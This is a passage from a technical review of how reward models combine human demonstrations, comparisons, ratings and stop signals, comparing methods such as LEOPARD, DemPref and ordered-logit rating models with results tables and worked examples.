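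The ordering is a strong assumption because it ranks good demonstrations above even the agent's future behavior. In HalfCheetah, the demonstrators seem to have earned about 3,000 points at most, while agents trained on their demonstrations averaged about 5,000. The ordering therefore ranked the agent's best attempts too low, but the agent evidently still improved.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the feedback. Therefore, if two sources rank the same pair in opposite ways, the loss cannot fall below log 2. Ordinary mistakes in comparisons also keep the loss high, so a high loss does not prove that the sources conflict.

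LEOPARD allows a separate β for each piece of feedback, but its weights also depend on the amount of data. The learner scales the loss of each source to a standard size, then weights it by the total number of time steps in that source's preferred behaviors. In HalfCheetah, a demonstration lasts 1,000 steps and each behavior in a comparison lasts 32. With four demonstrations in total and 32 new comparisons each round, the demonstrations' share of the weight falls from about 80% in the first round to about a third by the eighth as comparisons accumulate.

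Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with two baselines on four simulated tasks, with 16 random seeds for each setting. The first baseline learned a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. The second was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (Taranovic and colleagues, 2022). In adversarial imitation, a network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behavior, and the agent earns reward for behavior that the network classifies as a demonstration. The version with preferences adds a loss for comparisons. The table gives final scores on the true reward, where higher is better, using each baseline's best setting for each task. Mixtures of feedback types contain proportionally less of each type.

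| Method and feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation with preferences | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
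| LEOPARD, good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

With the same mix of comparisons and good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat both rival methods by a wide margin on every task. Most of this lead does not come from mixing feedback types, since in three of the four tasks LEOPARD did far better with comparisons alone than either rival did with both types. LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the rivals could not use, and Brown and colleagues reimplemented only the loss functions of the adversarial method, leaving out its exploration and its method of choosing comparisons.

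No mixture of feedback scored highest in every environment. Comparisons with good demonstrations did best in HalfCheetah, good demonstrations alone in Lunar Lander and Ant, and good and bad demonstrations together in Cliff Walking. Adding bad demonstrations to good ones cut the HalfCheetah score by more than 40%. Many of the smaller differences are within the noise. In HalfCheetah, for example, the standard errors are around 400 to 600 points.

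Cliff Walking is the only task where the feedback sources used slightly different rewards. The agent has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The demonstrators pursued the true reward, which is given only at the goal. The simulated person making the comparisons also gave credit for getting closer to the goal, to imitate human intuition. Agents trained on comparisons alone scored about the same as an agent that never reaches the goal. Adding those comparisons to good demonstrations did not visibly hurt performance, but the two rewards differed only mildly and both led toward the same goal.

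### One objective with a likelihood per type

Baur and colleagues stay closest to the product of likelihoods described at the start of this reference. Computing the exact posterior over neural-network rewards is infeasible because it would require adding up the probability of the feedback under every possible reward. They therefore use variational inference, choosing a simple family of distributions and training a network to find the member closest to the posterior.

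In their learner, the network takes a situation and an action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward. A second network estimates the action's long-run value, i.e. the total reward the agent can expect if it acts well afterwards. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops need this value. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of feedback of each type.
2. Sample a reward for every action in it from the first network's distribution.
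3. Compute the likelihood of each piece of feedback, with a separate formula for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops.
4. Adjust both networks to raise the sum of the log-likelihoods, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior and a penalty if the rewards and long-run values are inconsistent.

Baur and colleagues present this as a single objective that needs no manual balancing between types, though they acknowledge that the assumed noise models govern how much influence each type has. Using β improves on using an arbitrary coefficient because β describes how a person behaves, so a developer can try to measure it. Baur and colleagues knew the right values in their simulations because they generated the feedback themselves. With real people, someone has to supply the values, and a developer who sets β = 10 for demonstrations and β = 5 for comparisons has chosen weights by hand.

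The objective also averages the log-likelihood within each type, whereas a true product of likelihoods would sum it. Let k be the strength of the penalty for leaving the prior and n the number of items of a given type. Without the consistency penalty, the best distribution under this objective is the prior times each type's likelihood raised to the power 1/(k · n). Bayes' rule requires a power of 1 for every type, which no single k can give when the counts differ. In the grid worlds, k = 1/64 would give each of the 64 comparisons and 64 ratings a weight of 1, each of the 256 stops a weight of 1/4, and the one demonstration a weight of 64, as if it had been observed 64 times.

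Baur and colleagues searched for good values of k between 0.001 and 2, along with the strength of the consistency penalty, the batch size and whether to use importance weighting. Their released code lists 66 searches for each of two results tables, one for every combination of six tasks and eleven sets of feedback types. For one of the tables, each search tried at least 125 configurations and scored them by the true reward the agent earned. A developer with only human feedback has no such score, so the method could be harder to tune in practice than these results suggest.

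### More feedback or better feedback

The table shows how well agents performed with the learned rewards, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. In the two middle columns, each type came with a fixed amount of feedback, so the learner with all four types had more feedback in total. In the last two columns, every learner had the same total of 64 items (256 in Lunar Lander), and the search chose how to divide them between types.

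| Task | Best single type | All four types | Best single type, equal total | All four types, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 63 | 91 | 62 | 62 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 65 | 70 | 70 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 61 | 83 | 75 | 46 |
| Acrobot | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CartPole | 70 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 80 | 116 | 112 |

Training on all four types of feedback beat training on each type alone in four of the six tasks when the amount of feedback per type was fixed. It did not clearly do so in any task when the total amount was equal, so much of the benefit seems to come from having more feedback. A system that already collects stops and ratings still loses nothing by using them, but there is less reason to ask a person for four types of feedback instead of more of one type.

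Some pairs did better. With equal totals, combining demonstrations and ratings scored 99 in the cliff grid and 88 in the sparse one, well above any single type. Other pairs did badly. With fixed amounts, demonstrations alone scored 65 in the sparse grid, but adding comparisons reduced the score to zero. Baur and colleagues suspect that the two types had conflicting effects on the network during training, even though both came from the same true reward. With equal totals and new tuning, the same pair scored 60, so the original tuning or the balance between the types may have caused the earlier failure.

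Baur and colleagues also changed the physics of tasks, for example by adding wind to Lunar Lander, and trained new agents on the rewards learned before the change. Rewards learned from all four feedback types generally held up better than those learned from a single type.

### When one source is corrupted

Baur and colleagues tested the learner with almost random comparisons or an almost random demonstration. They also tested it with noise in the scores behind the ratings, with a simulated person who pressed stop far less readily than the learner assumed, and with all four sources corrupted at once. The table shows how much of its normal performance the joint learner kept, averaged over ten runs.

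| Corrupted source | Cliff | Sparse reward | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstration | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

Corrupting the demonstration caused most of the damage. In the first two grids, corrupting all the feedback was no worse than corrupting the demonstration alone. The learner already counts each action in a demonstration as a separate choice, and averaging within types also gives one demonstration as much weight as 256 stops combined. Corrupting the other sources may look harmless partly because they already had little influence.

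With a bad demonstration among its sources, the joint learner scored 38, 50 and 73 in the three grids. A learner given only the bad demonstration scored 15, 10 and 43, while one given only the clean comparisons scored 59, 80 and 78. Ignoring the demonstration would probably have been better than combining it with three good sources, although the differences are uncertain with ten runs each. The joint objective does not check whether one source disagrees with the rest, so the learner kept treating the demonstration as reliable, at the assumed β = 10.

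These corruptions were also fairly mild in that none consistently biased the feedback toward a particular wrong reward. Baur and colleagues leave systematic biases to future work.

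## Combining absolute ratings with pairwise comparisons

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so Alice's assistant could use them to rank the four flights correctly without learning whether any were acceptable to her. If she rated each flight separately, it could learn that too.

People use rating scales differently, which makes their ratings hard to compare. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the same outputs of eight AI systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correcting for differences in generosity would not have made them agree, because correlation ignores such differences and was only 0.17 or 0.18 between any two annotators.

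### Cutpoints

The standard statistical model of ratings gives the rater a set of cutpoints on the reward scale. The rating goes up by one each time the reward, as the rater perceives it, passes another cutpoint. In the most common version, called ordered logit, the probability that a behavior with reward r gets a rating of k or lower is

P(rating ≤ k | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c_k − r)))

where c_k is the cutpoint between ratings k and k + 1. Subtracting the value for k − 1 from the value for k gives the probability of a rating of exactly k. Baur and colleagues use the same likelihood for ratings in their joint learner.

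Suppose there are three ratings (bad, middling and good), with cutpoints at −1 and +1, and a behavior has a reward of 0.5. The chance of "bad" is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 0.18, and the chance of "bad" or "middling" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. That leaves 0.44 for "middling" and 0.38 for "good". A stricter rater with cutpoints at 0 and 2 would still say "middling" with probability 0.44, but the other two probabilities would swap, to 0.38 for "bad" and 0.18 for "good".

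*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains that the learner usually has to estimate the cutpoints from the ratings, along with the rest of the model. Adding 1 to every reward and every cutpoint changes none of the probabilities, so when the cutpoints are estimated, ratings only place a reward relative to the rater's own standards. Someone still has to fix the zero point, e.g. by setting one cutpoint by hand.

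Many reward models use regression on the raw score instead of cutpoints, minimizing the squared difference between the predicted reward and the rating. This fixes the level directly, but it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It can also create a conflict between ratings and comparisons that the rater never expressed. Suppose two answers both get the top rating of 5, and the rater prefers one of them. The regression loss is lowest when both rewards equal 5, so it penalizes the difference in reward needed to fit the comparison. Under ordered logit, both rewards can lie anywhere well above the top cutpoint, so one can be higher than the other.

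### One reward behind both signals

A learner can combine the signals by using the same reward r in both formulas and adding the two losses. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) does something similar for images, with one hidden quality score behind both signals and separate scale parameters for each dataset. Sharing the reward also spreads information between items. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note that once comparisons have linked A, B, C and D, a rating of B alone can change the estimates of the other three.

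When ratings and comparisons conflict, the shared reward is a compromise between them. If someone rates A "good" and B "bad" but then prefers B in a comparison, and the cutpoints are at −1 and +1, the rewards that make these three judgments most likely put A ahead by two thirds of a unit. The learner in effect treats the comparison as a mistake. If the person prefers B a second time, the best fit puts B ahead by almost half a unit. As with Alice's flights, the result depends on how much feedback of each type there is.

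### How often people's ratings and comparisons disagree

If two answers both get a 4 and the person prefers one, the rating and the comparison are consistent, because two different rewards can lie between the same cutpoints. The comparison adds detail that the rating scale is too coarse to capture. The two types of feedback conflict when A gets the higher rating but the person prefers B.

Even reversals do not prove that the person has two different rewards in mind. Suppose A has a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of −0.5, with the same cutpoints as before. A person who follows the model exactly will give A and B the same rating 33% of the time, and their ratings and their comparison will favor different answers 27% of the time. Interpreting a reversal rate therefore requires an estimate of how many reversals noise alone would produce.

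Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured the disagreement between ratings and comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences*, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons that allowed "equal" as an answer. The table covers 500 comparisons by people and 42,000 by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

| Ratings and comparison | People | GPT-3.5 |
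|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but one answer preferred | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but no preference | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite orders | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper reports that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time, but only about a quarter of the disagreements in the human data are reversals, where the two signals pick opposite winners. When both signals picked a winner, people reversed themselves 34% of the time. That rate is high, but the comparisons were also noisy. A fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality, as one would expect if noise caused many of the reversals.

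Noise probably doesn't fully explain why ratings and comparisons conflict, because annotators sometimes gave different reasons for the two judgments. In one case, they preferred the denser of two responses when they saw both, but marked it down for its density when they rated it alone. A single reward cannot represent a person who applies different standards to the two tasks.

Later studies found closer agreement between ratings and comparisons, but under easier conditions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two chatbot answers for helpfulness, then say which was better and by how much. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in ratings. But the annotators had just rated both answers side by side, and the analysis averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, annotators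 consistently preferred one answer, which supports the view that many mismatches come from a coarse rating scale. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a small study in which the majority preference always matched the order of the ratings, but many of the pairs had ratings far apart, such as 1 and 4.

One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of a PRISM participant who scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

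Ratings and comparisons can also disagree when they are used to test reward models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on ratings raised the win rate against a reference chatbot by 5.3 points, and the model trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons. Most reward-model benchmarks use comparisons, so they may understate what ratings contribute.

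### Turning ratings into comparisons

The simplest way to combine ratings with comparisons is to convert the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4. This discards how high the ratings were, and it produces no winner when they tie. Wang and colleagues tried it on human ratings in early experiments and found the results "comparatively lackluster" next to direct human comparisons.

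*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) handles ties better, in a study where people judged image quality. Two images with equal ratings each get half a vote, unless someone has compared them directly, in which case that answer replaces the tie. Ratings therefore set the order between categories, and comparisons set the order within them. The researchers use comparisons only where the ratings left a tie, so neither signal can reverse the other. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it would not catch an image that raters had put in the wrong category.

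### Using the strength of a preference

A comparison can include some of the information in a rating if the person also says how much better one answer is. Wang and colleagues coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as m = 1, 2 and 3, and multiplied the usual loss by m:

scaled loss = −m · log P(preferred answer over the other)

The scaled loss multiplies each comparison's loss by m, the strength of the preference, so a "much better" judgment counts as three ordinary comparisons. The margin loss instead subtracts m from the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula, so a strong preference calls for a larger gap. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, while those trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a successor dataset, kept the scaled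 loss.

A strong preference mainly shows a larger gap in reward, so it is odd to treat it as more evidence. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead applies ordered logit to the difference between the two rewards, with cutpoints separating "slightly better" from "better" and so on. The learner estimates these cutpoints from the data. It needs a penalty on their size because, if the model already fits every judgment, scaling up all rewards and cutpoints by the same factor always lowers the loss further.

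The researchers trained three language models on each of two human-labeled datasets and scored them on two benchmarks. Ordered logit with symmetric cutpoints had the best average in 7 of the 12 cases, so it is competitive but not a clear winner. It handled changes in how people use the scale well. When they shifted every label by one level, its RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, against 0.84 with clean labels. But the cutpoints apply to differences between answers, so the method still cannot show whether either answer is good.

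### Training on ratings first

Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model by regression on the helpfulness ratings and then continued training it on the comparisons. The table shows the RewardBench scores.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
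| Ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1 |

The extrapolation pushes the network's weights further in the direction the comparisons had moved them. Using both signals gave a small gain of 0.7 points over ratings alone before extrapolation, and only with the scaled loss.

The second stage also removed the absolute scale that the ratings had provided. The helpfulness ratings ran from 0 to 4, and the model trained on them mostly stayed within that range. After the comparisons and the extrapolation, rewards ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and scores could only be compared between answers to the same prompt. The combined model is therefore better for ranking answers, and the rating model for deciding which answers are good enough to keep.

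All of this feedback came from people, but it provides little evidence about how to handle conflict because Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators differed most and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero.

### Keeping the level

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used comparisons to order the items and ratings to set their absolute level. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert worked on one of three categories and both compared and rated the same paintings. Experts agreed more on the rankings from comparisons (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on those from ratings (0.70). This difference remained after the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

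They then picked paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on and used them as anchors. While the learner fits scores to the comparisons, it repeatedly pulls each anchor toward the value its rating implies. Finally, a curve fitted to the anchors maps all scores onto the 1-to-5 scale. Scores from two ranking methods differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 without them. This shows that anchors make the scores more stable across methods, but because both methods used the same anchors, it doesn't show that the scores are right.

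*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings in one reward model for chatbots. The model gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9, and training raises the chance that the preferred answer gets the higher score. For answers that also have a quality label, training concentrates the probability on scores of 1 to 3 for "bad", 4 to 6 for "normal" or 7 to 9 for "good".

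The labels cut the calibration error of a 32-billion-parameter model from 10.6% to 5.2%, but had mixed effects on accuracy. Across four model sizes, they lowered RewardBench scores by 0.2 to 2.4 points and raised the average on three other benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0. An AI system produced most of these labels, with simple manual correction. With finer labels made by people for role-playing conversations, the overall score rose from 68.1 to 70.2. The method has no rule for cases where the preferred answer has the lower rating, because it allows only label pairs in which the preferred answer is rated at least as high as the other.

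### Learned weights between two losses

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, let the learner set the weights itself. They read each rating twice, once as a category to predict and once as a number to fit by regression, and combined the two losses as

L = L_cat / (2u²) + log u + L_reg / (2v²) + log v

where training adjusts u and v along with the reward model. For a given L_cat, the best u² is equal to L_cat, so the learner ends up dividing each loss by its own size. This stops a loss from dominating just because its units are large. But whatever the network can fit closely also gets more weight, so with two feedback types the formula could favor a consistently biased source, just as weighting by ensemble uncertainty can.

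In six simulated control tasks, with 2,000 ratings per run, the method beat an earlier one that used only the categories. Learned weights did better than equal weights in most settings. The researchers generated the ratings from reward boundaries they set by hand, rather than collecting them from people. Both losses used the same ratings, so the experiments did not include pairwise comparisons or test a conflict between sources.

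### Which to ask for first

Goldberger and Rudi studied how to divide a limited budget between ratings and comparisons to find the best few items in a large pool. Early comparisons often waste effort, e.g. by establishing which of the two worst items is better. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings give a rough picture with less effort, and comparisons can then separate the leading candidates. Their method chooses the next question by how much it should reduce the expected loss from wrongly including or excluding an item.

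The first version of the learner asked for too many ratings because it chose questions simply to reduce its uncertainty. Ratings reduce uncertainty about the average reward of all the items, and comparisons do not, but raising or lowering every reward by the same amount never changes which items are best. Other learners that choose their own questions could have the same problem. The corrected version beat the few existing alternatives, but only in simulation.

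## Demonstrations as a starting belief, refined by comparisons

A popular approach in robotics is to form a starting belief about the reward from one or two demonstrations, then revise it using the person's answers to comparison questions. The demonstrations cover the whole task at once but may be clumsy. Comparisons are easier to get right, though each provides at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) turned this approach into a method called DemPref, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) improved how it chooses questions.

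### How DemPref works

DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of known features:

r(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains, e.g. the average height of a robot's gripper, and w lists the weights. Alice's flights have the same form, with hours and dollars as the features. The learner has to find w, whose length is at most 1, which fixes the scale. It works in four steps:

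1. The person gives demonstrations. Starting from a uniform belief, the learner sets b(w) ∝ exp(β_D · w · ΣΦ(ξ)), where the sum runs over the demonstrations and β_D is their own rationality coefficient.
2. The learner searches for the pair of trajectories that would make the most useful comparison.
3. The person picks one, and the learner multiplies b(w) by the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer under each w.
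4. The learner repeats steps 2 and 3 until the best remaining question would provide less information than it costs, for example in the person's time.

Bıyık and colleagues set β_D by hand, mostly to 0.02, whereas comparisons have an implicit value of 1. The formula in step 1 is a shortcut that leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which also depends on w. The learner therefore comes to value whatever the demonstration contains a lot of, even if every other possible trajectory contained just as much.

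In simulation, a single demonstration replaced many comparisons. After one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref was as close to the true weights as a learner without demonstrations was after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a reaching task for a robot arm. These results are averages over eight runs per condition, and the demonstrations came from an optimizer that knew the true reward.

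Palan and colleagues also had 15 people teach a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each participant trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers picked these amounts because they gave similar accuracy with a simulated person. Participants judged the robot trained with comparisons to be better at the task and preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for each). They did not find it significantly easier to train (p = 0.30), and some complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

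Many participants struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, so their demonstrations were probably worse than the simulated ones. The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not move toward the goal, because its learned reward gave too much weight to the obstacle. The study is good evidence that comparisons can make up for clumsy demonstrations. It doesn't show what the one demonstration added, because no participant trained the robot with comparisons alone.

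### Choosing the questions

The original DemPref chose its questions by volume removal, which selects the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most of the learner's current belief about w. Bıyık and colleagues use a version of the volume removal score that, for two options, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the learner's predicted chance that the person picks the first option, averaged over that belief. This score is highest when p is one half, i.e. when the learner predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either option.

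But p is also one half when the two options are identical. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a question always gets the highest possible score, although its answer reveals nothing. Volume removal can't distinguish between a learner that doesn't know what the person wants and a person who has no preference.

Information gain separates the two:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

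H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty about the answer, averaged over what they might want. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can easily give. The table shows the scores of three questions for Alice's assistant before it has any feedback, with its three values of w equally likely.

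| Question | Predicted chance of the first option | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest flight or fastest? | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 bits |
| Second cheapest or fastest? | 62% | 0.47 | 0.62 bits |
| Cheapest or an identical flight? | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal ranks the useless question as high as the best one and higher than another good one. In practice, the options it picks often differ slightly but are so similar that people struggle to choose between them.

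In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random rewards each, information gain learned faster than volume removal and led to fewer wrong answers. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal a lot, but information gain still performed better. The two methods need about the same amount of computation.

Bıyık and colleagues then asked people questions from both methods in random order, 15 from each method per task. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks and 12 in one with the physical arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to keep their answers consistent, so everyday users might answer less consistently.

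A question that is easy to answer can still confuse people about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions chosen to be informative can seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering.

### When the order matters

If the learner updates its belief exactly, the order in which it processes a fixed set of feedback makes no difference, because the posterior is a product of likelihoods. Calling the demonstrations a "prior" doesn't make them weaker or stronger evidence. Order can still matter for three reasons.

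Earlier feedback affects which questions the learner asks. Before any feedback, the most informative question for Alice is whether she prefers the cheapest flight or the fastest. Once the learner has seen her book the cheapest flight, it learns more by asking her to choose between the cheapest and the second fastest (0.30 bits, compared with 0.23 for the original question).

Approximation can also make the order of answers matter. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends information gain from rewards that are weighted sums of features to rewards represented by neural networks. Its learner tracks uncertainty about only a few combinations of the network's parameters. It updates on the newest answer alone, treating the choice formula as a straight line near its current estimate. That estimate depends on earlier answers, so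 the same answers in a different order can lead to a slightly different belief. The usual alternative, retraining several networks on all the data after every answer, is much slower. In simulated control tasks, the new method needed no more comparisons than the alternatives and ran faster.

The last reason is that a network trained on demonstrations and then only on comparisons can forget what it learned from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when their reward model lost the absolute scale of the ratings after further training on comparisons. Continuing to train on the earlier data can reduce the problem. Many larger systems instead use the demonstrations to train the policy and the comparisons to train the reward.

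Bıyık and colleagues prove that a learner that collects demonstrations first and then chooses its comparisons by information gain learns at least as much about w as one that does the reverse. The proof splits the total information into a part from the demonstrations and a part from the comparisons. The demonstrations contribute the same amount whenever they arrive. The comparisons contribute at least as much if they come second as if they come first, because the learner can take the demonstrations into account when it chooses them.

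This argument works for a single question but is incomplete for a series. The learner picks each question without looking ahead, and picking the best question at each step does not always produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that choosing questions this way comes with no guarantee. The theorem's conclusion probably still holds in most cases.

The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations would be the same whenever the person gave them. But someone who has answered 15 questions may have noticed what the robot misunderstands, and so give a more useful demonstration. "Information" here means how far the learner's belief should narrow if its models of the person are right. If a model is wrong, the belief can narrow around the wrong reward.

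In four simulated tasks, Bıyık and colleagues combined one demonstration with up to 15 comparisons. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than using it later. They used a single, error-free demonstration because the difference almost disappeared with more. Leaving the demonstration out hurt much more than using it later.

### Whether to ask for a demonstration at all

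The theorem applies to demonstrations that the person is going to give anyway. When a learner can request either type, the best choice depends on how reliable the person is. Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose freely in eight small grid worlds, and it asked for demonstrations early on and comparisons later. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when the person is noisy, and they conclude that always starting with demonstrations is not good enough. This is consistent with the theorem, because a very noisy demonstration barely changes the starting belief, so it matters little whether the learner uses it early or late. The person's time might be better used on comparisons.

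Even without noise, the best type of feedback depends on how much of it there is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than unlimited demonstrations. The proof extends to corrections and stops, because any constraint that these types place on the weights could also come from a comparison. But comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity only under the paper's assumption that at least one comparison adds a constraint that the other feedback type does not already imply.

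With little feedback, the ranking reverses. An experiment in a small grid world with two features sampled between 1 and 20 pieces of each type of feedback. Demonstrations left the fewest weights still possible at every budget, and comparisons caught up only at around 15 to 20 pieces. The comparisons were random, however, and choosing them by information gain would probably have let them catch up sooner.

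These results support the usual order, demonstrations first and then comparisons, when the demonstrator is reliable and the budget is small. They give no reason to trust demonstrations over comparisons when the two conflict, since noise-free feedback about a single reward never conflicts. A learner can also choose the feedback type at every step instead of fixing the order in advance. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) uses information gain to choose among demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

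### When the starting belief is wrong

A single misleading demonstration can outweigh several comparisons. Suppose Alice really has w = 0.9 but booked the cheapest flight on impulse. With β = 1, that booking is about 105 times as likely under w = 0.5 as under w = 0.9. She then says she prefers the fastest flight to the cheapest. This answer has a probability of one half under w = 0.5, so each time she gives it, the odds in favor of w = 0.9 can at most double. She has to give it seven times before w = 0.9 becomes more probable than w = 0.5, with 55% of the posterior.

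The seven answers must also be independent. If Alice is only repeating what she remembers saying before, her later answers are not new evidence, but the assistant would still count them as new.

A better question would speed this up. If the assistant asked the person to choose between the fastest and the second cheapest flights, three answers in favor of the fastest would be enough, because a person with w = 0.5 would usually choose the second cheapest. Trusting the booking less helps even more, since at β = 0.1 a single answer to the original question is enough.

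Additional demonstrations can make a wrong starting belief harder to correct. In the simulated reaching task, DemPref learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, though still faster than from none. Palan and colleagues think the demonstrations were worse in this task, so adding more of them concentrated the belief further from the true weights. They recommend using just one. This is a sensible default for clumsy demonstrators, but it discards evidence from good ones.

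Palan and colleagues also tested a version of DemPref that lets the person overrule their own demonstration. Each question shows the demonstration next to two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next question. In the driving task, this version learned as much from 10 questions as the standard version did from about 20 when the demonstration was good, and from well over 25 when it was poor. Ranking a new trajectory above the demonstration is also direct evidence that the two types of feedback conflict, but DemPref does not use this evidence to adjust β_D.

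### Keeping only part of the starting belief

A demonstration can be reliable about some features and misleading about others. Someone carrying a knife across a kitchen may avoid the stove but forget to keep away from other people. Merker, Walker and Bobu note in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) that a standard learner then has to use its first questions to correct its belief about the neglected feature. A single β_D cannot solve this, because lowering it also discounts what the person taught well.

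The method sorts the features into three groups. If a feature varies little across the demonstrations, the learner assumes the person was paying attention to it and keeps its belief about that weight. If a feature varies a lot, the learner discards what the demonstrations implied and starts from a flat belief. A language model identifies features irrelevant to the task, and the learner sets their weights close to zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favors those about the neglected features, since the learner is most uncertain about them.

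The researchers simulated a robot arm in two scenes, with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Across 20 such cases, the method earned an average of 13% more reward than the standard learner after five questions and 11% more after ten. The largest gain was 31%, after four questions in one case. When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it was at a disadvantage until the comparisons replaced the lost information.

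The learner can also show the person which feature it is uncertain about. Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people. In every condition, each person answered 10 questions for each of two simulated tasks. The partly flattened belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and using both worked better than using either alone. The researchers identified the neglected feature for the learner, so the study does not test the sorting step.

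Explanations also have a drawback. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated people considered only the feature they were told about, so their answers did not show how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly complained about not knowing how much priority to give the named feature.

The sorting step detects inattention but not consistent bias. If a driver always follows the car ahead too closely, the gap varies little between demonstrations, so the method would treat the gap as well taught. It would then keep its starting belief about the gap, even though the driver would want a larger one as a passenger.

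## Using demonstrations to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward

A learner can use demonstrations only to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward model. The two sources then cannot give the reward model conflicting training signals, because it is not trained on the demonstrations. DemPref, by contrast, uses both sources to learn the reward.

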